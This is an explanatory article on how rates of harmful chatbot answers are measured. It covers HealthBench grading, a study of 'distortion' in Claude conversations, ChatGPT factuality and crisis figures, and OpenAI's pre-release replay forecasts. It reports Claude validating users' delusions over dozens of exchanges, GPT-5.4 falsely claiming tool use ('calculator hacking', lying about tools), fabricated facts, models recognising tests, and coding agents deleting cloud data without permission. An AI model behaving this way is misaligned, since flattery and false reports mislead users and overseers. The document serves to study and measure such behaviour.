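OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, scores the overall quality of health answers. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, written with the help of 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The conversations came from language models and from people testing models, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty, so they aren't a sample of everyday use.

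Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer shouldn't do. An LLM judge decides which criteria the answer meets and adds up the points. The answer's score is that total divided by the most points it could earn, and the model's overall score is the average across conversations.

In September 2026 OpenAI published these scores out of 100, after correcting an error in how it had first tested GPT-6 Astra.

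| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard, 1,000 difficult conversations | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus, criteria on which physicians agreed | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional, clinicians' use | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI adjusted these scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet criteria. On HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Without this deduction, Astra would have scored 68.2.

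OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking progress because it thinks the original HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, where differences between scores are no longer a good guide to differences between models. But HealthBench Professional tests how well models help clinicians, so a developer could make steady progress on it without learning much about the advice patients receive.

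### Why an average score can hide dangerous answers

Models lose most points for leaving out things that would have made an answer better, and a dangerous answer can still score well. Astra's score of 58.3 therefore doesn't mean that 41.7% of its answers are dangerous, nor does its 95.5 on the Consensus version mean that 4.5% are.

Suppose the criteria for the calf question give 10 points for advising same-day care and 30 for everything else, such as explaining strains clearly and suggesting safe pain relief. The original answer could earn 30 of the 40 points, or 75%. An answer that said only "get this checked today" would earn 25%, even though it is much safer.

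Averaging scores across conversations also hides failures. A model that scores 60 on each of 100 conversations has the same average as one that scores 63 on 95 of them and 3 on the other five. *HealthBench* also looked at the worst of several answers to the same question, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that performance fell by a third on this measure. To get a rate of dangerous answers, a team would have to mark certain criteria as critical and count the answers that fail any of them.

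Even that would miss dangers that no criterion covers. Farrow and colleagues took model answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical tests, had a second model insert one clinical error into each, and scored both versions against the same criteria. The score often didn't change. In one example, the altered answer gave a dose a hundred times too high and scored about the same as the safe one.

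The physicians who wrote the criteria couldn't have foreseen every false statement a model might make. Farrow and colleagues caught more of the errors by adding criteria for specific error types or by checking answers against medical sources. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers, so a team using them would need doctors to sort real errors from false alarms.

### Harm that depends on the reader

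The calf answer is dangerous for anyone with a clot. Other answers can be harmless to most people but risky for someone who is pregnant or has alcohol use disorder, as *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) points out.

In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues tested how much safety ratings change when the judge knows about the user. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro health and finance questions based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as chronic illness, debt and isolation. An LLM judge then rated the safety of the same answers on a seven-point scale, with and without seeing a user's profile.

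Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". With a high-vulnerability profile, the average fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, the ratings stayed the same or rose slightly.

Users might partly solve this problem by mentioning their circumstances. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question, ratings for the most vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the ratings the judge gave without a profile. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than choosing those that users said they would be likely to mention, largely because the two lists were similar.

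The size of the effect is uncertain because the team didn't check the LLM judge against human experts. The judge might mark an answer down whenever the reader is described as vulnerable, even if the advice suits them. But the basic problem doesn't depend on the judge, because any grader who knows nothing about the reader has to imagine one, and different graders may imagine different people.

The harm rate can depend heavily on which reader the answers are graded for. Suppose 1,000 people ask about fasting to lose weight, 30 of them take insulin, and all receive an answer that doesn't mention the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Grading for a typical reader gives a harm rate of 0%. Grading each answer for the person who asked gives 3%, and counting any answer that could seriously hurt a foreseeable reader gives 100%.

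The 3% figure is closest to what most people mean by the rate of harm, but transcripts seldom contain enough information to calculate it. As a compromise, graders can record which group an answer endangers, and researchers can then estimate from other data how many of the people asking belong to that group.

### Signs of a bad definition

Low agreement between graders is the clearest warning, but a raw percentage can overstate agreement. Farrow and colleagues had 12 clinical reviewers judge whether inserted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, with two reviewers for each of 117 pairs of answers. The two agreed on 69.2% of pairs. But reviewers said yes 80.3% of the time, and two people answering at random with that frequency would agree on about 68% of pairs (0.803² + 0.197²), so the reviewers did barely better than chance. This is partly because every pair contained a deliberate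 error, which left few harmless cases for them to agree on, but their judgments are still a poor basis for deciding which individual answers are harmful.

HealthBench has far more data on disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, where a wrong label matters most. The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. It scored 0.71 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the physicians, depending on the theme.

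Consistent differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their labels, so replacing the strictest and most lenient ones would hardly reduce disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty made no difference to how often they disagreed. A team can therefore reduce some disagreement by telling graders what to assume when a user hasn't given their age or medications, but most of it would probably remain, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

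It is also a warning sign if the rate changes greatly when the rule's wording changes slightly. For the calf question, an answer that mentions a clot but advises waiting a week is harmful under the rule "fails to recommend same-day care" but not under "fails to mention a clot". Before grading thousands of answers, a team can label a few hundred under both wordings and see how much the rate changes.

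Cutoffs on a severity scale can have the same effect. In *IatroBench*, at least half of the omission scores for the model Mistral Large were 1 or higher, but only 16.7% were 2 or higher. Lowering the cutoff from 2 to 1 would at least triple the reported rate of harm. A team whose results depend this much on the cutoff should publish the rate at both cutoffs, with examples of answers that count as harmful only at the lower one.

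## Measuring rates in a released model's conversations

The company that runs a chatbot has the best sample of everyday use, a log of what people asked and what the model answered. Outside researchers can write test questions or recruit volunteers, but only the company can sample at random from nearly all conversations. It also has to protect the privacy of its users, whose conversations contain names, diagnoses and things they may have told nobody else.

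Suppose someone on warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe, and the model wrongly approves. A provider could count that answer as follows.

1. The provider draws conversations at random from a fixed period, and this one is among them.
2. Software removes the person's name and other identifying details.
3. A small, cheap model screens out conversations that almost certainly don't contain the harm, such as requests to fix a spreadsheet. It keeps this one because it mentions medicines.
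4. A stronger model applies the written definition of harm and rates the error as severe.
5. Doctors label some of the same conversations, so the provider can see how often the stronger model is right.
6. The provider publishes the share of conversations with a severe error, but not the conversations themselves.

Screening saves a lot of money because most conversations have nothing to do with the harm. But the count misses any harmful case that the small model discards, so the provider also needs to check some of the discarded conversations.

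### 1.5 million Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to know how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values.

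Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining conversations for three kinds of "distortion potential", each on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | Claude validates a questionable belief or gives biased information | Claude confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information |
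| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgment to Claude |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across different areas of life |

When a conversation was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted. To learn what the flagged conversations had in common, the team used Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing individual users. A language model summarised each conversation, software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group using illustrative quotations instead of users' exact words.

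Sharma and colleagues checked both models against human labels. Haiku kept almost 90% of the conversations that humans rated moderate or severe on any of the measures. Opus's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but this test is lenient because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass on everything except the severe cases. The test also counts mixing up moderate and severe as agreement, although the headline rates depend on that boundary.

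Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. The severe rates for the other two kinds were lower, but still above one in 10,000. If Haiku discarded a tenth of the severe reality distortion cases, the corrected rate would be about 0.084%. The choice of cutoff matters much more. The team's analysis of reality distortion drew on 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, which is about 0.5% of the sample and six times the severe rate. (When the true rate is this low, even a small share of false alarms can also inflate it considerably.)

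About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% for healthcare and wellness and less than 1% for software development. The healthcare figure includes conversations in which people repeatedly asked Claude what to do and followed the answer, even if the advice was good, so it doesn't measure how often the medical information was wrong.

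Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, which lowers Claude's overall rate. Coding help makes up only 4.6% of ChatGPT requests. If software conversations produced no severe cases, and Claude's other conversations were otherwise like ChatGPT's, the same behaviour would give ChatGPT a severe reality distortion rate of about 0.12% instead of 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at their rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce 76,000 severe cases daily. They caution that rates probably differ substantially between providers because the models and the users differ.

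The descriptions of the groups help in deciding what to test. Outright fabrication was rare. More often, a user proposed something, Claude enthusiastically agreed, and the user built on the agreement. In one group, people who thought they were under surveillance presented ordinary coincidences as evidence, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. A test of single factual questions would miss this pattern because the conversation becomes more harmful as it goes on.

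### Signs of realised harm

Signs of realised reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%). Signs of realised action distortion appeared in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had validated. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

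Opus looked for these signs in both moderate and severe cases. The 720 conversations where it found them are about one in ten of the 7,200 rated moderate or severe. Dividing 0.048% by 0.076% would wrongly suggest that almost two-thirds of severe cases led to real distortion, because the 0.048% can include moderate cases.

The true share is probably higher. Opus could detect harm only when the user gave some sign of it in the same conversation, so it would miss a person who sent a message, lost a friend as a result and never told Claude. People who still believe something false won't express regret about it, and most users in the realised reality distortion cases still held their false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found no realised value judgment distortion in the December sample, but they don't take this as evidence that none occurred.

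They describe the realised rates as likely lower bounds. That is reasonable if missed cases are the main problem, but false alarms raise the measured rates, and the study found some. When the team looked for users who treated Claude as an authority over them, one of the most common patterns the classifier flagged was the reverse, with users telling Claude to call them "Master". Similar mistakes could inflate the counts of realised harm, though a statement like "I regretted it instantly" is fairly clear evidence.

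### Why approval ratings are a poor safety signal

Chatbots usually let people rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are plentiful and easy to collect, but looking for low ones may miss harmful answers. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated Claude interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion.

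The results for realised harm help explain why. Interactions with signs of realised reality distortion also had above-average approval, since someone who has adopted a false belief usually thinks the conversation went well. Approval was much lower for interactions with realised action or value judgment distortion, where people had often expressed regret.

This finding means that a provider can't treat a high approval rate as evidence of safety, and that training a model to earn more thumbs-up could make some of these harms more common. It doesn't prove that people prefer to be misled, because the ratings applied to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

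Providers often train models with a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts they had designed to provoke distortion, then used a standard Anthropic preference model to pick the best answer to each. This selection didn't substantially change the share of disempowering answers. The preference model was less biased towards them than raw user ratings would suggest.

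Rated conversations are also a poor measure of trends. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, particularly around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It rose within high-risk subjects as well, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. But the people giving ratings may have changed. If better models give users less reason to complain about bugs and bad code, emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the ratings even if their number stays the same. Sharma and colleagues used rated conversations for the trend only because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a limited time.

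### Factual errors in ChatGPT

OpenAI has measured how often its models get facts wrong. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), it ran its models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. An LLM judge with web access extracted the factual claims from each answer and marked the errors as minor or major. The card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these results.

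| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3, the previous reasoning model | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o, the previous fast model | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% |

The large improvement, from 22.0% to 4.8%, applies to GPT-5 thinking, which spends longer reasoning. OpenAI described GPT-5 main as the fast model that answers most questions, so its 11.6% rate was closer to what the typical user experienced. Someone who received 110 answers a month from GPT-5 main would have got about 13 with a major error, compared with about five from GPT-5 thinking.

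Minor errors were much more common than major ones. GPT-5 thinking made an average of 7.2 correct claims per answer. If 4.5% of all its claims were wrong, it made roughly one incorrect claim for every three answers, even though only about one answer in 21 had a major error. The same calculation for o3 gives slightly more than one per answer.

To check the judge, OpenAI had people independently assess the claims the judge had extracted, and they agreed with its verdicts on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which is plausible because the judge could search the web. But disagreement on a quarter of claims is a lot when the model's measured error rate is 4.5%. Separate agreement rates for claims the judge marked as true and as false would make the result easier to interpret.

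The 4.8% figure is more than 60 times the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the two measure different things, so they don't show that Claude is 60 times safer than ChatGPT. OpenAI counted answers with any major factual error, including errors that would affect nobody, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations that could seriously distort someone's view of reality. Neither figure measures the share of answers that could injure someone.

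OpenAI also measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, after withdrawing an overly sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It compared GPT-5 main with GPT-4o in early A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions of a product at the same time. In a random sample of answers, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. The similar results are encouraging, but OpenAI gave only the relative change for real use, not the rates.

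### From ordinary conversations to flagged ones

The August 2025 figures are hard to follow through later models because OpenAI changed its published tests. Aigazine summarised the results for GPT-5.2, again on prompts meant to mirror real conversations. The share of answers with a major error was 5.8% for GPT-5.2 thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 thinking and 7.3% for GPT-5 thinking.

GPT-5 thinking had scored 4.8% in the August chart. Its score then rose, while the share of its claims that were incorrect fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. Changes to the prompts, the judge or the model could have contributed. Comparing the 5.8% with August's 4.8% would suggest that GPT-5.2 was less accurate than GPT-5, but OpenAI's side-by-side comparison found it more accurate. Comparisons within one report are therefore much safer than comparisons between reports.

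OpenAI later began testing models on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on such conversations than its predecessor. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used these conversations for its only hallucination test, and the GPT-6 Astra card did the same in September. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also listed a section on flagged cases.

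The GPT-5.6 and Astra tests measure whether the new model makes any factual error in the flagged conversation and whether it repeats the error the user reported. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones much less often, and that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. These comparisons are useful, but the denominator is now conversations in which an earlier model had already failed and someone had noticed, rather than answers in general.

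Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors, 100 obvious and 900 subtle. Users flag one in ten of the obvious errors and one in a hundred of the subtle ones, so a test set built from these flags contains ten obvious errors and nine subtle ones. A new model that fixes every obvious error and no subtle ones would make 53% fewer errors on this set, but only 10% fewer in real use. The gap could be larger for health information, since patients often can't tell that an answer is wrong.

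OpenAI still measures factual errors in live health conversations, but it reported the 71% fall in those errors without a starting rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. To show progress on everyday errors, a provider could publish the flagged-case results with an absolute rate from a random sample, using the same judge for the old and new models.

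### ChatGPT users in crisis

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that emotional dependency and distress were hard to measure, partly because they appeared to be rare. It published estimates on October 27 in a blog post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The post also reported how often the model's answers met OpenAI's standards in deliberately difficult conversations, before and after an October 3 update.

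| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Acceptable answers on difficult conversations, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27%, 92% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77%, 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50%, 97% |

(The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The scores in the psychosis row come from a test covering other mental-health problems as well.)

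ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was about 1.2 million. If the 0.15% share has stayed the same, about 1.8 million of the 1.2 billion users in December 2026 would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

The first two rows describe the people who use ChatGPT, not what ChatGPT did to them. A user who mentions a suicide plan counts towards the 0.15% whether the model responds well or badly, and may have been in crisis before opening the app. Emotional attachment is closer to an effect of the product, but a person may also seek out a chatbot because they are already isolated.

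Combining the columns doesn't give a rate of harm either. After the update, 9% of answers on the difficult suicide conversations still fell short. Nine percent of 1.2 million is 108,000, but using that as the number of people who receive an inadequate answer each week means assuming that real conversations are as difficult as the test. It also means counting only one answer per person, when people in crisis may send dozens of messages. To measure the rate, OpenAI would need to draw a random sample of real conversations with signs of crisis and publish the share in which the model responded badly.

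OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update, developed with more than 170 mental-health experts, cut inadequate responses by 65% to 80%, but OpenAI again gave no starting rate. OpenAI also found that the hallucination rate on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose slightly with the update, from 49% to 52%.

OpenAI has updated the difficult tests in later safety documents. In simulated conversations with adversarial users, 99.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages met OpenAI's policies for mental health, up from 82.0% for GPT-5.5. For self-harm, 85.6% did, slightly down from 86.8%. These scores don't update the October 2025 estimates of how many users are in crisis.

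Google, Meta and Microsoft don't appear to have published comparable rates for their chatbots. Applying OpenAI's shares to Gemini's billion monthly users would be a guess, because the two services may attract different people and OpenAI's figures are weekly.

### What the logs leave out

Even a provider can't sample every conversation. OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT conversations in the GPT-5.6 card included only those from users who let it use their data to improve its models. People who refuse may be more worried about privacy, and some may ask about more sensitive things. Suppose 30% of users opt out and receive harmful answers twice as often as everyone else. If the measured rate is 0.1%, the true rate is 0.13%. The provider could partly correct for this by adjusting for country, age or amount of use, but it would still have to guess what the missing users discuss.

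OpenAI also excluded conversations containing images or other media, so its sample misses cases where someone shares a photo of a rash, a pill or a page of test results. In these cases the model could misread the picture as well as give bad advice. Sharma and colleagues removed all images from the rated conversations they studied, so the judge assessed Claude's answers about images without seeing what the user had shown it.

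These rates also don't cover every product that uses the models. Sharma and colleagues studied only Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Other companies build apps on the same models and add their own instructions and safeguards, so the rate for Claude.ai may not apply to a symptom checker that runs on Claude. OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis likewise cover ChatGPT, not every service built on OpenAI's models.

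Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately. A user might ask about a headache on Monday, a stiff neck on Tuesday and a fever on Wednesday, and receive three answers that each seem reasonable. Together, these symptoms would lead a doctor to consider meningitis, but a judge shown only one conversation might find nothing wrong. Linking each user's conversations would reveal more of these cases but give users less privacy.

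The largest gap in the logs is what happens after the chat ends. The model told the person with a swollen calf to rest for two weeks. The log would probably look the same whether they ignored the advice and saw a doctor that day or followed it and the clot reached their lungs.

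## Predicting rates before release by replaying real conversations

A provider can count harmful answers in its logs only after people have received them. Deployment simulation estimates their rate before a model is released. The developer takes questions that people recently asked its current model, puts them to the new model, and grades the answers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method at OpenAI on the company's own models.

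### One conversation in five steps

Suppose OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4 and replays a conversation in which someone on warfarin told GPT-5.2 about a sore knee, got some advice, and then asked it to look up whether ibuprofen is safe.

1. OpenAI draws messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, and the ibuprofen question is among them. It removes identifying details, keeps the conversation up to and including that question, and discards everything after it, including GPT-5.2's answer.
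2. GPT-5.4 writes its own answer, with tools and settings as close as possible to those of the released product. It rightly warns against ibuprofen and adds that it has just checked a medical guideline, although it never ran a search.
3. An automated audit looks through the replayed answers for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking.
4. OpenAI adds anything important to its list and fixes the instructions that an LLM judge will use for each behaviour. The judge labels this answer as lying about tools. If 200 of every 100,000 replayed answers get that label, the forecast for GPT-5.4 is 0.2%.
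5. After release, the same judge labels real GPT-5.4 conversations under the same instructions, and OpenAI publishes how far off the forecast was.

The new model writes only one answer in each conversation. GPT-5.2 gave the earlier advice about the knee, and nobody knows how the person would have replied to GPT-5.4. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. Simulating more turns could still matter for harms that build up slowly, such as the conversations in which Claude endorsed a user's suspicions over dozens of exchanges. Replaying the fortieth exchange shows whether a new model would go along with a delusion that the old one had already encouraged, but not whether the new model would have encouraged it in the first place.

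### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used only the slower Thinking versions of these models and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files.

The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as hiding uncertainty or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

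The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it made the replay more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the actual rates the next day. The team therefore made all its main forecasts before seeing the actual rates, but not all of them before the release. It also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

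It compared replay with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's challenging prompts, the test prompts that earlier models had handled badly. The other assumed each behaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model.

Replay usually predicted correctly whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common. In 13 cases across the three releases, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI also had challenging-prompt scores. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses for challenging prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't predict any change. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and challenging prompts seven. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and challenging prompts in 16.

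Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each release, predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. A log scale compares rates by their ratio, so predicting 2 when the answer is 1 counts the same as predicting 200 when the answer is 100. Some behaviours are always far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation between forecasts and actual rates was about 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts would have given about 0.87.

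The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
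| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay did not beat the assumption of no change, although Williams and colleagues had predicted it would. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have supported their prediction). For GPT-5.4, both methods were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

The score depends on how unlikely the actual count would be if the forecast were correct, which gives common behaviours the most weight. Replay gained a lot on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. It lost about as much on fabricated facts, where it predicted that the rate would halve, but the rate rose by a fifth.

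Replay did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine steadier ones. This is an advantage because developers care most about large changes. But before release, a developer doesn't know which behaviours will change, so they can't tell which forecasts to trust.

The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. The forecast implied that the problem had nearly disappeared, but the rate had roughly tripled, so assuming no change would have been more accurate.

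Replay's estimates were closer to the observed rates than those from challenging prompts for six of nine kinds of disallowed content, with a p-value of 0.047. But the team had corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, and it doesn't treat this result as confirmation. With the forecasts it registered before release, the p-value was 0.13.

Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit in step 3 can find new problems. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that auditing a replay would have revealed it before that model's release. It is the only new kind of misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT traffic from these releases, so the evidence is one success with a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The team concluded that no new kind of misalignment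 occurred in more than about one in 35,000 answers, assuming the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, a behaviour at that threshold would appear 90,000 times a week. Developers therefore still need red-teaming, or sampling methods designed for rare events.

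### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people ask the new model different things. Williams and colleagues used an extra replay to separate these two sources of error.

They had GPT-5.4 answer questions from its own real conversations again. The model and questions were the same as in real use, so any large difference between the replayed and actual rates had to come from the replay environment. They then compared these answers with GPT-5.4's replayed answers to questions from GPT-5.2's users. The model and environment were the same for both sets, so the difference came from the questions.

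The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replayed answers with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed. If they are right, that is encouraging for the method, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

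The two errors can also cancel out. If a faulty environment halved the measured rate of some behaviour and outdated questions doubled it, the forecast would still match the actual rate after release. A developer that checked only the final forecast would miss both faults.

What people ask a model changes over time. The researchers tracked weekly rates and found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI also adjusted its models' instructions during those periods, so changes in what people asked may not explain all of this variation. Still, the finding suggests that developers should replay the most recent conversations they have. It also means that a rate can rise after a release for reasons unrelated to the new model.

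### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user, which would make the result too optimistic. Standard tests are easy to recognise because many contain exam-style questions or instructions to save work in a file such as "solution.py". In a replay, everything the model reads before answering comes from a real conversation.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests for every type of standard test they tried, including mathematics questions, coding tasks and tests of deception. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, according to OpenAI. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help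 with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model considered how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as scheming and cheating. It explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 1.2% to 26.8% of the test samples. On all three measures, the rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

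This advantage is greater over artificial tests than over challenging prompts. Many of OpenAI's challenging prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI says that tests drawn from such conversations don't have the same problem.

### Use in later system cards

OpenAI published experimental replay estimates in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, then used the method more fully for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It replayed GPT-5.5's ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, but not with the two smaller GPT-5.6 models. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, disallowed mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, and concealed uncertainty would fall by 10%.

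OpenAI compared a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, instead of with the old model's real rates, to reduce the effect of faults in the environment. When it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But its threshold for calling a change significant gives each behaviour up to a 10% chance of a false alarm. If it tested 20 behaviours, it could get about two false alarms by chance.

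The company hadn't been able to check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 fairly, because it had changed its replay software after making them. One of the method's main attractions is that developers can check its forecasts against what happened, but they can do this fairly only if they keep their measurements the same from one release to the next.

The only deployment simulation OpenAI lists in its September card for GPT-6 Astra covers its own employees' work with Codex, its coding agent. The GPT-5.6 card had a replay forecast in its section on model safety, but OpenAI listed none in that section of its October update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna or its October addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI therefore continued to use replay after July, but the September and October cards contain less information about ordinary ChatGPT use.

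Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they change files and contact other systems. An unreleased model that did this on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real transcript alongside a replayed one and had to pick the real one. It mistook the replay for the real transcript 49.5% of the time when the simulator had these resources, up from 11.6% when it didn't. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would do so 50% of the time.

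OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both the new model, Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's answers (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Astra's rate was 53% lower.

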